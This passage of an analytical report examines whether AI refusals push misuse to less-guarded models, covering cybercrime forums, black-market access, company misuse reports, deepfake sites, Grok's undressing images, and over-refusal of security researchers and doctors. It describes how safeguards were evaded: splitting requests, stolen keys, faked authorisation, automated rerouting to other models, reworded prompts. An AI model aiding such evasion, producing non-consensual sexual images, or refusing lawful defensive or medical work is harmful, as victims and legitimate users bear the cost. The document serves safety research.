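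These counts can't show whether people moved to open-weight models, because the product names did not include DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral. Hughes and colleagues also warn that threads picked by the classifier overrepresent vibe coding, and those threads make up 548 of the 575 in the 2026 reading sample. The earlier sample had 600 other threads to correct for this.

The forums are also open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups or professional gangs. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, guides and services would have appeared for sale on the forums, as they did after earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for common crimes but weaker for a group with a valuable method, which has good reason to keep it secret.

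Their data end in July 2026, a month before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. The complaint that offline models are far worse was probably fair in 2025, but it may no longer hold for people who can afford the hardware or rent access.

### Another model, or a better account

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, from the security company ReliaQuest, describes a clearer shift, with a growing preference for open-weight models without refusals, including Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum users keep ranked lists of such models. One Russian-speaking user, replying to complaints about having to pose as a certified security specialist, wrote of the GPT models: "Their censorship gets stronger and stronger with each update."

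ReliaQuest gives refusals as only one reason cybercriminals move to open-weight models. It also says that these models behave more predictably, can run privately on the user's own machine, and don't depend on a provider keeping the session open. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for fear of a ban or the police might have left even if it had answered every question.

In July 2026, however, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require considerable expertise and computing power. His account and ReliaQuest's could both be true if hackers' preferences are shifting but most have not yet moved. ReliaQuest quotes individual posts and Walton offers a professional judgement, but neither gives a count. Both companies also sell protection against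 the attacks they describe.

Asking which model criminals use may also be too simple, because some use several. The operators OpenAI described in October 2025 planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the work. After a refusal, someone who already uses several models can move only that task to another model and keep using the first for everything else.

A refused user may also be able to keep using the same model through a less restricted account. OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted security professionals looser access for defensive work. ReliaQuest found a forum user who called such accounts the only stable option. He considered Claude Fable 5 smarter than the models those accounts offered, but thought even the smartest model was useless if he couldn't get past its restrictions. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for an account.

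These accounts could be worse than an open-weight model. The criminal gives up little or no capability, so k in the last section's formula, the relative harm of an attempt that moves, could be close to 1. But the AI company can still monitor the account and close it. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the sellers had anything to deliver.

### Could black-market prices measure how well refusals work?

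If refusals make a service harder to provide, sellers should charge more for it. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that generate sexual images of real people over time, as a rough measure of how well some safeguards work. One such service charged $1 a picture in 2023. The same idea could apply to hacking services.

ReliaQuest found these asking prices on the forums. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

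| What the seller offers | Asking price | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Account meant for vetted security professionals | $140 at first, later up to $600 | Looser than normal |
| API keys for several companies' models | 80% below the official price | Presumably normal |
| Subscription to a copy of WormGPT | $15 or $50 a month | Few or none, according to the seller |

We can learn little about refusals from the discounted keys. Resellers can undercut the official price because many of their keys are stolen, so a low price mainly reflects a large supply of stolen keys.

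A better measure would be the premium buyers pay to avoid the filter. Suppose black-market access to a model costs $20 a month with its filter working and $120 without it. The filter then costs a determined buyer roughly $100 a month. If an equally capable open-weight model without refusals became available for $20, the premium would disappear, because nobody would need to pay $120. Comparing the price of a leading model with that of WormGPT would not work, since the difference would also reflect quality.

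Even the premium could mislead, because a price can rise when more criminals want to get past a filter, even if the filter has not improved. The seller of the vetted accounts said he had raised his price because of high demand. Researchers would need to know how many accounts were sold as well as the price. They would still miss people who gave up after a refusal and never looked for a seller, and those people may account for much of the filter's benefit.

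Fraud distorts the prices further. Hughes and colleagues saw scams offering fake access to Claude increase markedly in 2026. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details.

### Which Claude models did attackers use?

AI companies, unlike forum researchers, can see what people ask their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only case involving Fable or Mythos, which are more capable and more heavily guarded, was one of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers.

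This could be displacement between Anthropic's own models, since it put its strictest filters on its strongest models and found the misuse on the others. But there are simpler explanations. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos to the general public, so most attackers had no chance to misuse it. It launched Fable 5 in 2026, partway through the period, and investigations take time, so recent models were less likely to appear. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases rather than a typical sample.

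Fable's absence from the reported cases is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used it overall. The report describes roughly 35 operations, excluding distillation. Assume that attackers chose models in the same proportions as other customers, and that each operation used only one. If Fable handled 2 per cent of all use over the period, there would be about a 49 per cent chance of finding no Fable case among the 35. If it handled 10 per cent, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent, and its absence would need another explanation. Anthropic could test for displacement more directly by checking whether accounts that Fable refused then sent the same requests to Opus.

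Three cases do show safeguards influencing the choice of model, though none of them involves an ordinary cybercriminal.

One case involves a scientist who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The scientist worked from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked this kind of research. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. It does not claim that the scientist intended harm.

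A business can easily automate the move. In another case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, including some who were working on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Claude's refusals annoyed these customers, so the platform's developer added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. He also wrote a test to check that requests Claude would refuse never reached it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users now need almost no effort to get past a refusal by Claude, since the software changes models for them.

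The distillation case involved Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, its Chinese name. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's staff tried to extract Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers to security puzzles. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and the staff eventually gave up on it. According to Anthropic, they switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They took most of the answers from the other company's model and used Opus mainly to grade them.

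Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so if those answers helped to train it, the other company's weaker safeguards may have affected far more people than that company's own users. Anthropic doesn't show how much the answers contributed to the finished model. It is also judging a competitor, as it was when it tested GLM-5.3.

The cybercriminals in the report mostly kept using Claude and worked around its refusals. An Iranian operator who was building malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less well when he split the work into harmless-looking pieces across many sessions. Other attackers used stolen API keys, which saved them money and hid their activity among the real owners' requests. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

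Some criminals looked for a stronger model. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but he failed. He evidently thought a more capable model was worth a great deal of effort, whereas the forum users in ReliaQuest's account would settle for any model that was good enough and didn't refuse.

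Like OpenAI in the Takaichi case, Anthropic cannot see what users do after they leave for good, so staying and rewording look more common than they are. Its investigators also found that a service does not always use the model it names. They report that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, believed he was using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. A survey would have recorded him as a Kimi user, although Claude received the request.

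### Did capable open-weight models cause the predicted harm?

By the autumn of 2026, the argument had moved from individual users to the total number of attacks. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. GLM-5.3 later offered similar skills in some areas to anyone who could run it. Nathan Lambert concluded in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, based on the lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3.

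A wave of critical software flaws then became public, including some in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code. Some commentators called the month "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains its software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it.

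Much of the disagreement is about what would count as the predicted harm. Lambert took the warnings to mean that AI would cripple essential computer systems, which had not happened. But he also expected a clear increase in security incidents if Mythos leaked, which he described as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. A moderate rise in attacks would therefore fit both his view and the milder warnings from the other side.

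The October disclosures are also poor evidence of harm, because defenders search for flaws too, and when a flaw is published, somebody is usually fixing it. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. This shows a dangerous ability, but a criminal would still have to get victims to open the page before Firefox's makers fixed the flaw, and then find something worth stealing.

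On 3 November, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding. Better evidence came three weeks later, when the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

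Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) explains that the attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that connect an AI model to hacking tools and keep it working through a task with little supervision. Many were built for security teams to test their own networks. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

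The two November statements can both be true. When a criminal who used to work by hand starts using AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total stays the same. This may explain part of the marked rise. But the agency also says that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, so some of the rise is probably additional crime.

### Growth is not the same as displacement

Neither statement tells us whether refusals sent anyone to a less-guarded model. Suppose that criminals had been carrying out 120 AI-assisted attacks a month, 100 with guarded models and 20 with less-guarded ones. Here are three ways the numbers might change:

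| Attacks with guarded models | Attacks with less-guarded models | Total | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 180 | Growth, with no sign of switching |
| 40 | 80 | 120 | Switching, with no growth |
| 70 | 110 | 180 | Some of each |

According to the NCSC, the total rose and open-weight models played a part. This is compatible with both the top and bottom rows. Telling them apart would require a count of attacks that used guarded models, and nobody seems to have published one. A criminal who buys a stolen key to Claude or ChatGPT is still using a guarded model, so the part of the rise that came from resold access happened despite the filters and is not a sign that criminals left to avoid them.

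Even a clear switch to less-guarded models would not prove that refusals caused the switch. Open-weight models are often cheaper, so some attackers would have changed models to save money. Others live in countries where the American companies don't offer their services. A criminal who never asked Claude for anything and chose GLM-5.3 because it was cheap and good at hacking adds to the harm from open-weight models, but refusals didn't push that criminal there.

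Timing is a partial test of why people switch models. If refusals drive them away, use of less-guarded models should rise when a major company tightens its filters, even if no new open-weight model appears. If better models attract them, the rise should follow a release. The increase that the NCSC reported began in September, soon after the release of GLM-5.3 in August, which suggests that the new model attracted people. But this is a single coincidence, and Anthropic had also strengthened its filters earlier in the year. The forum users' own explanations are still better evidence that refusals push people away.

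The frameworks may make such moves easier. Anthropic found attackers using PentAGI, one of the frameworks the NCSC named, or something similar while working with Claude. If a framework can run on several models, an attacker who meets a refusal could switch models by changing a setting and keep the same tools, targets and stolen passwords. The forum users who turned to offline models after late 2024 had to give up much more to switch.

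## Have makers of sexual deepfakes moved to less-guarded tools?

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made sexual image or video of a real person who did not consent to it. Many people who make them never relied on well-guarded tools and have long used software they run themselves. When a website closes or a host bans their models, much of the activity continues elsewhere. But a far larger wave of these images came from Grok, a mainstream chatbot that complied with simple requests, and that wave shrank after its owners restricted it.

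Researchers can count deepfakes more easily than cyberattacks because people post many deepfakes on public forums, but researchers can't see what people make in private.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025. Its operators blamed a supplier that had permanently withdrawn an essential service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a single shock and looked for its effects on three other sites.

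One was the Adult Requests board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on the board, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro don't name the other two sites, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with a deepfake section, and Website B is an image site where users tag uploads by category.

They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each deepfake section, they found a weighted mix of the site's other pornography sections that closely matched its weekly activity before the House vote on 28 April, then used that mix to forecast its later activity. Suppose the best match is 60 per cent section X and 40 per cent section Y. If X has 1,000 posts in a later week and Y has 500, the forecast is 800. If the deepfake section has 1,100, the gap is 300.

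They then repeated the calculation for the other sections, which the shock should not have affected, and ranked them by how sharply each departed from its forecast. The table gives the average weekly gaps over the 23 weeks after the vote. A new contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Section | Gap in posts per week | Gap in new contributors per week | Rank of the change in posts |
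|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | No reliable forecast | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No reliable forecast | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose well above the forecast in the first three sections, while the changes in the last two could easily be due to chance. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each of ten sections has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck.

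The increases started at different times. Activity on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess their illegal content by 16 March. On Website B, new contributors increased immediately after the shock, but posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose steeply. Activity on the 4chan board exceeded its forecast soon after the vote. An incident had taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so part of the early increase may have been a backlog of requests.

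Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity between platforms rather than suppressing it, and that activity also grew overall.

### Displacement, or growth that was coming anyway?

The evidence for growth is stronger than the evidence for displacement. The forecasts assume that, without the shock, the deepfake sections would have kept pace with other kinds of pornography. But AI image and video tools were improving, which would increase posts in an AI section and have little effect on a section of ordinary photographs. So the gap could have opened even if MrDeepfakes had stayed online. Steady growth in AI use would also explain why Website A rose before the vote.

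The sizes of the sites support the same conclusion. Over its seven years, MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or about 134 posts a week. If all of them had moved to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of its weekly gap of 737 posts. The extra contributors on Website A add up to about 2,560 over the 23 weeks, more than MrDeepfakes had in its lifetime.

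These comparisons are rough because MrDeepfakes may have been busier than its average by 2025, and the count of new contributors can include the same person twice. Some people who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may also have started posting elsewhere, which would also be displacement. But the site's uploaders alone were too few to produce the increase.

The targets also differed, since MrDeepfakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, whereas most requests on the 4chan board seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. If former MrDeepfakes users had driven the increase, we might expect more celebrity material on Website B, but there were slightly fewer posts tagged as celebrity material than forecast. This is weak evidence, because the tag also covers genuine photographs and users may have avoided it once the law was in the news.

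A better comparison group would be AI-made pornography of fictional people. It benefits from the same improvements in technology, but neither the closure nor the law targeted it. Researchers could also check whether usernames from MrDeepfakes appear on the other sites.

The same weakness means that the study cannot rule out deterrence, since deepfake activity might have grown even faster without the law and the closure. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) note in *It Takes a Forum* that the law did not require websites to set up a process for removing images until May 2026. That was more than seven months after Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end, so their study tests the threat of the law more than its enforcement.

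Another limitation is that the study looked at the closure of a sharing site, which affects users differently from a refusal filter. After a closure, users still have the software on their computers and need only a new place to post, while someone whose request an AI model refuses has to find another tool. Finding a tool is probably harder for a beginner than finding a place to post, so the study may overstate how readily refused users would move.

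### Civitai's ban and the models that reappeared

A ban by Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models, comes closer to an AI refusal because it made the tools themselves harder to get. Most of these tools are adapters, small files that adjust a general image model so it can draw, for example, a particular person. Someone with a powerful home computer can make one from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

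Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured the supply before the ban. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. They found fewer than 200 such models in a narrower search of Hugging Face.

Neither number measures abuse directly, because someone might use a downloaded model to make thousands of sexual images or none. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site, but it could not control what people made on their own computers, and many of the models had tags such as "sexy".

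Under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai tightened its rules on content showing real people in the spring of 2025. In April it stopped people earning money from such content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned AI models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

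Users started copying the models before the ban took effect. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face. The copies had bland names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users instead looked up the original model on a separate website, which linked to the copy.

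The reporter identified the copies from a list of deleted models that the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had compiled. Their paper *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that models people downloaded before the ban may also survive on private computers and in private channels.

About one deleted model in ten therefore turned up on Hugging Face, but this doesn't mean that the ban removed 90 per cent of the supply. The reporter could find only copies that the archive's website listed, and the archivists may have saved the most popular models first. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* also found that a few users appeared to have uploaded much of the material, so a few people can preserve models for everybody else. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models after Transformer sent it the links.

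Other models moved even faster. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. It found a mass move from Civitai to CivArchive, a site that lists models and links to copies elsewhere, on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The timing suggests that the new restrictions, rather than a better alternative, caused the move. This evidence shows where the files went, but not how many people followed them or what they made.

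Many banned models are still easy to find. By May 2026, about 12 per cent of the 23,947 models that Wang and colleagues collected were available through CivArchive despite a ban by their original host. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) looked at sexual models that 4chan users had shared, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once. This share is higher, probably because 4chan users were recommending models they still wanted to use.

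The ban did cause some inconvenience. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that people had been forced to make new adapters privately, and that he couldn't find the ones he wanted for two celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues, who studied a different 4chan board from June to November 2025, found a brief rise in mentions of models, adapters and similar resources in July and August. They call this possible displacement from Civitai, but their data start after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with activity before it.

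People who can't make deepfakes themselves often fail to get them from others. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4 per cent, received one. Cui and colleagues, who matched faces in requests and replies, put the figure at 23 per cent on the Adult Requests board in early 2026. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text and probably missed some replies. Banned models may remain available to skilled users while beginners still struggle to get an image.

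### What happened when Grok said yes

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offered beginners an easier way. It has an account on the social network X, where a user could reply to somebody's photograph, mention @Grok and ask for a change. The edited picture would appear in public under the original post. In late December 2025, Grok apparently began granting large numbers of these requests. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that users could still get results by asking it to "put her in a transparent bikini".

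Estimates of the volume vary, partly because they cover different periods:

- Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day. Five leading deepfake websites averaged 79 an hour in the same period, as Fortune (2026) reported in a second article.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 190 a minute, or 11,400 an hour.

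Both estimates include suggestive images as well as nudity, so the average Grok image was probably less explicit than one from a deepfake site. Many of the Grok images were still abusive, and they appeared where the victim and people she knew could see them.

X and xAI then restricted Grok in steps. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, and *Grok'd*, by the research group CIR, describe these restrictions.

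| Date in January 2026 | Restriction on X | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images with Grok | Use Grok's own website, which required no login or payment |
| 15 January | X announced measures to stop @Grok making intimate images of people | Make sexualised images of individuals with Grok, as of 20 January |

AI Forensics collected 20,000 of @Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, and 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 per cent. This suggests that xAI had changed what Grok would produce before X announced its new measures.

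The number of images showing people in minimal attire may have fallen even more steeply than their share, because fewer people could use the tool. Before the paywall, verified users accounted for 22 per cent of all images. If they carried on at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, there would be 22 images after the restrictions for every 100 before. The number showing people in minimal attire would fall from 53 to about two, a drop of 96 per cent.

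Other changes could account for part of the decline. The first sample came from the height of an online craze, which might have faded anyway, and users may have become more cautious once governments began investigating. The later users were all subscribers, who may have wanted different pictures. Even so, the share fell from about half to less than a tenth in two weeks, and the new safeguards probably contributed.

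### Demand that depends on ease

People could already make sexual deepfakes before Grok. According to Cui and colleagues, some apps that undress people in photographs charged as little as six cents an image. Yet Grok produced far more than the leading deepfake sites. Even if each of the five sites in Oh's comparison averaged 79 images an hour, together they made fewer than 400. If all their users had switched to Grok and kept the same pace, they would have accounted for only about 6 per cent of its 6,700 images an hour.

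Much of the demand therefore seems to have come from people who would not have looked for a special tool. Grok was already in an app they used, and they needed no jailbreak or technical skill to use it. CIR examined about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half repeated the same or similar phrases. Some users could copy a request they had seen and paste it under another woman's photograph.

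The public setting probably created some of the demand too. In AI Forensics' sample, 95 per cent of posts mentioning @Grok were replies to other people's posts. A user who wanted to humiliate someone, or to join in with a crowd, could do it in seconds. A downloaded model can make a more explicit picture, but it would be a poor substitute for many of Grok's users because they would have to install it, learn to use it and then post the result.

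Oh's comparison covers only a few websites, and nobody knows how many images people were already making privately with undressing apps. If that number was very large, more of Grok's users may have come from those apps than the comparison suggests. But ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image tool are better guarded than Grok, and CIR notes that they were "far less visibly abused at scale". When a mass-market tool refuses these requests, it probably prevents some images that nobody would have made any other way.

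### Where did Grok's users go?

None of these studies followed Grok's users after the restrictions. Cui and colleagues came closest by collecting posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Open-weight models dominated there. The Stable Diffusion family produced 42 per cent of the fully AI-generated images, and the Wan model produced two-thirds of the videos. But 4chan users had already preferred such models, and the posts were all collected after X's restrictions began, so the data cannot show whether former Grok users had joined the board.

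The figures suggest that few of Grok's users could have ended up on the 4chan board. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 sexual deepfakes there in 41 days, or about 25 an hour. At Oh's estimated rate, Grok had made that many sexualised images in less than four hours. Even if displaced Grok users had made every deepfake on the board, they would have replaced less than half a per cent of Grok's earlier output. The 4chan images were more explicit, however, so they would have replaced a larger share of the harm than of the images.

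Other users may have moved to undressing apps or private groups, which the 4chan data don't cover. Some probably stayed with Grok. The 9 January paywall left Grok's website open, so the less-guarded tool that was easiest to reach came from the same company. In early February, Reuters found that Grok could still make sexual deepfakes, according to Social Media Today.

In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos on Grok's website, including non-consensual deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that users often got past the filters by avoiding explicit words. Researchers told WIRED that the filters still seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums complained about the tighter rules. But Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had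 not shown that its safeguards worked.

Researchers could still test for displacement if undressing apps or their payment companies released weekly figures for December and January. The five sites in Oh's comparison would be a good place to start. If one in ten of Grok's sexualised images had moved to them, they would have gained about 670 images an hour, more than doubling their combined output even on the higher reading of Oh's average.

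## Do refusals also send lawful users to less-guarded models?

Refusals do send some lawful users to less-guarded models. In July 2026, leading hosted models refused to analyse an attack on Hugging Face's own systems, so the company's security team turned to GLM-5.2. But few such cases are well documented, and the available usage data cannot show how many other people have left guarded models because of refusals.

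The formula for the share of harm prevented counts only harmful attempts, so it leaves these users out. When a defender leaves, the guarded provider loses a customer and can no longer see that customer's requests, from which it might have learned what a new attack looks like. The less-guarded model gains a user, and a developer with more users can more easily raise money for a better model. Criminals can use the better model too, so the loss of lawful users could eventually raise k.

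### Why filters block defenders

Attackers and defenders often need the same help. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says trying to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and worth fixing, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). Instructions for exploiting the bug could also show an attacker how to break in.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

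Even a fairly accurate filter can block more lawful users than criminals, because lawful users are far more numerous. Suppose 10,000 people ask for security help and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the criminals and 10 per cent of everyone else stops 95 criminals and 990 lawful users.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse lawful users, using 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8 per cent for requests about making a system harder to attack. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised defenders, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. Newer models may behave differently.

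It would be risky for a filter to accept such claims unchecked. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by presenting his attacks as authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations in total, and he got past those by rewording his requests. Uren concludes that nobody can tell lawful security work from crime without knowing more about the user.

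The problem also affects medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4 per cent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4 per cent of requests to diagnose rare diseases. GPT-5 refused none of these, and Opus 4.8 refused almost none. A doctor refused by Fable 5 could therefore switch to another mainstream model and would not need an open-weight one. Anthropic says that blocked requests pass automatically to Opus 4.8, which would keep these users on an Anthropic model, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this transfer in any of 1,945 refusals.

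### How many security researchers left?

In late July 2026, several news sites reported that American filters were driving security researchers to open-weight models. Begeek's account and Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) both appear to be based on a single TechCrunch report of 23 July. Together they cite five named researchers and one anonymous one.

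Only Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, says refusals are pushing researchers to models such as GLM, and neither account names anyone who switched for that reason. Paolo Stagno's team at Crowdfense does use local models to find flaws and write exploits, but mainly to keep valuable secrets from leaking. It would probably use them even if hosted models never refused. The anonymous researcher, who works for a maker of smartphone components, finds Anthropic's tools almost useless once they detect security work, but neither account mentions a switch to another model. The other three discuss the filters or how they use AI, but don't mention changing models.

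Better evidence comes from two users who switched models after being blocked. One is Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the break-in. The hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in-house, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

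Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. But it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The other is Daniel Fox Franke, a security specialist whose case Antipov (2026) reports in *«Унизительно»*. Franke was using GPT-5.6 Sol to find out why a search program kept crashing. The model generated answers, but a separate classifier kept blocking them, even after he limited the task to reading the source code of the program and one library. He switched to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and found a bug in Linux, though he has not proved that it causes the crashes.

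Franke did not try Claude, because he expected its limits to be stricter. Anthropic's logs would contain no record of a refused request from him, so a company that counts only blocked requests will underestimate how many lawful users its filters put off.

### What the order of 12 June did

A much larger group of users lost access to a guarded model in June, when the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, the publicly available Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The department's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

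The Commerce Department's order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, writes that the department told Anthropic to disable the models for every user, but the order did not require that.

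| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The order took effect, and Anthropic suspended both models |
| 26 June | The department exempted approved organisations from the licence rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public again |

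The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19. Other Claude models stayed available throughout.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Sivesind gives the date as 13 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of model traffic, reports that Z.ai announced the model on 16 June and published its weights the next day. Either way, Z.ai must have started training it well before the order, so the order may have helped the model gain users but did not cause Z.ai to develop it.

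The suspension stopped all use of Fable 5, including work that no filter would block, so it was not a refusal. But it led to a stricter filter. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Did Fable's users move to GLM?

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) has the best data on individual users. Hua followed 297 software developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Researchers can see which model a developer used because Claude can add a line to each proposed code change naming the model that helped write it.

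| Period | Share of changes naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Before the suspension | 82.3% |
| During the suspension | 0.9% |
| After access returned | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 per cent of the changes named Opus 4.8. These developers evidently found a substitute within Anthropic's range, and the number of changes they proposed each day did not fall. But the percentages cover only work that carries Claude's label. They would not include a developer who moved entirely to GLM-5.2, so they don't measure how many people left Anthropic.

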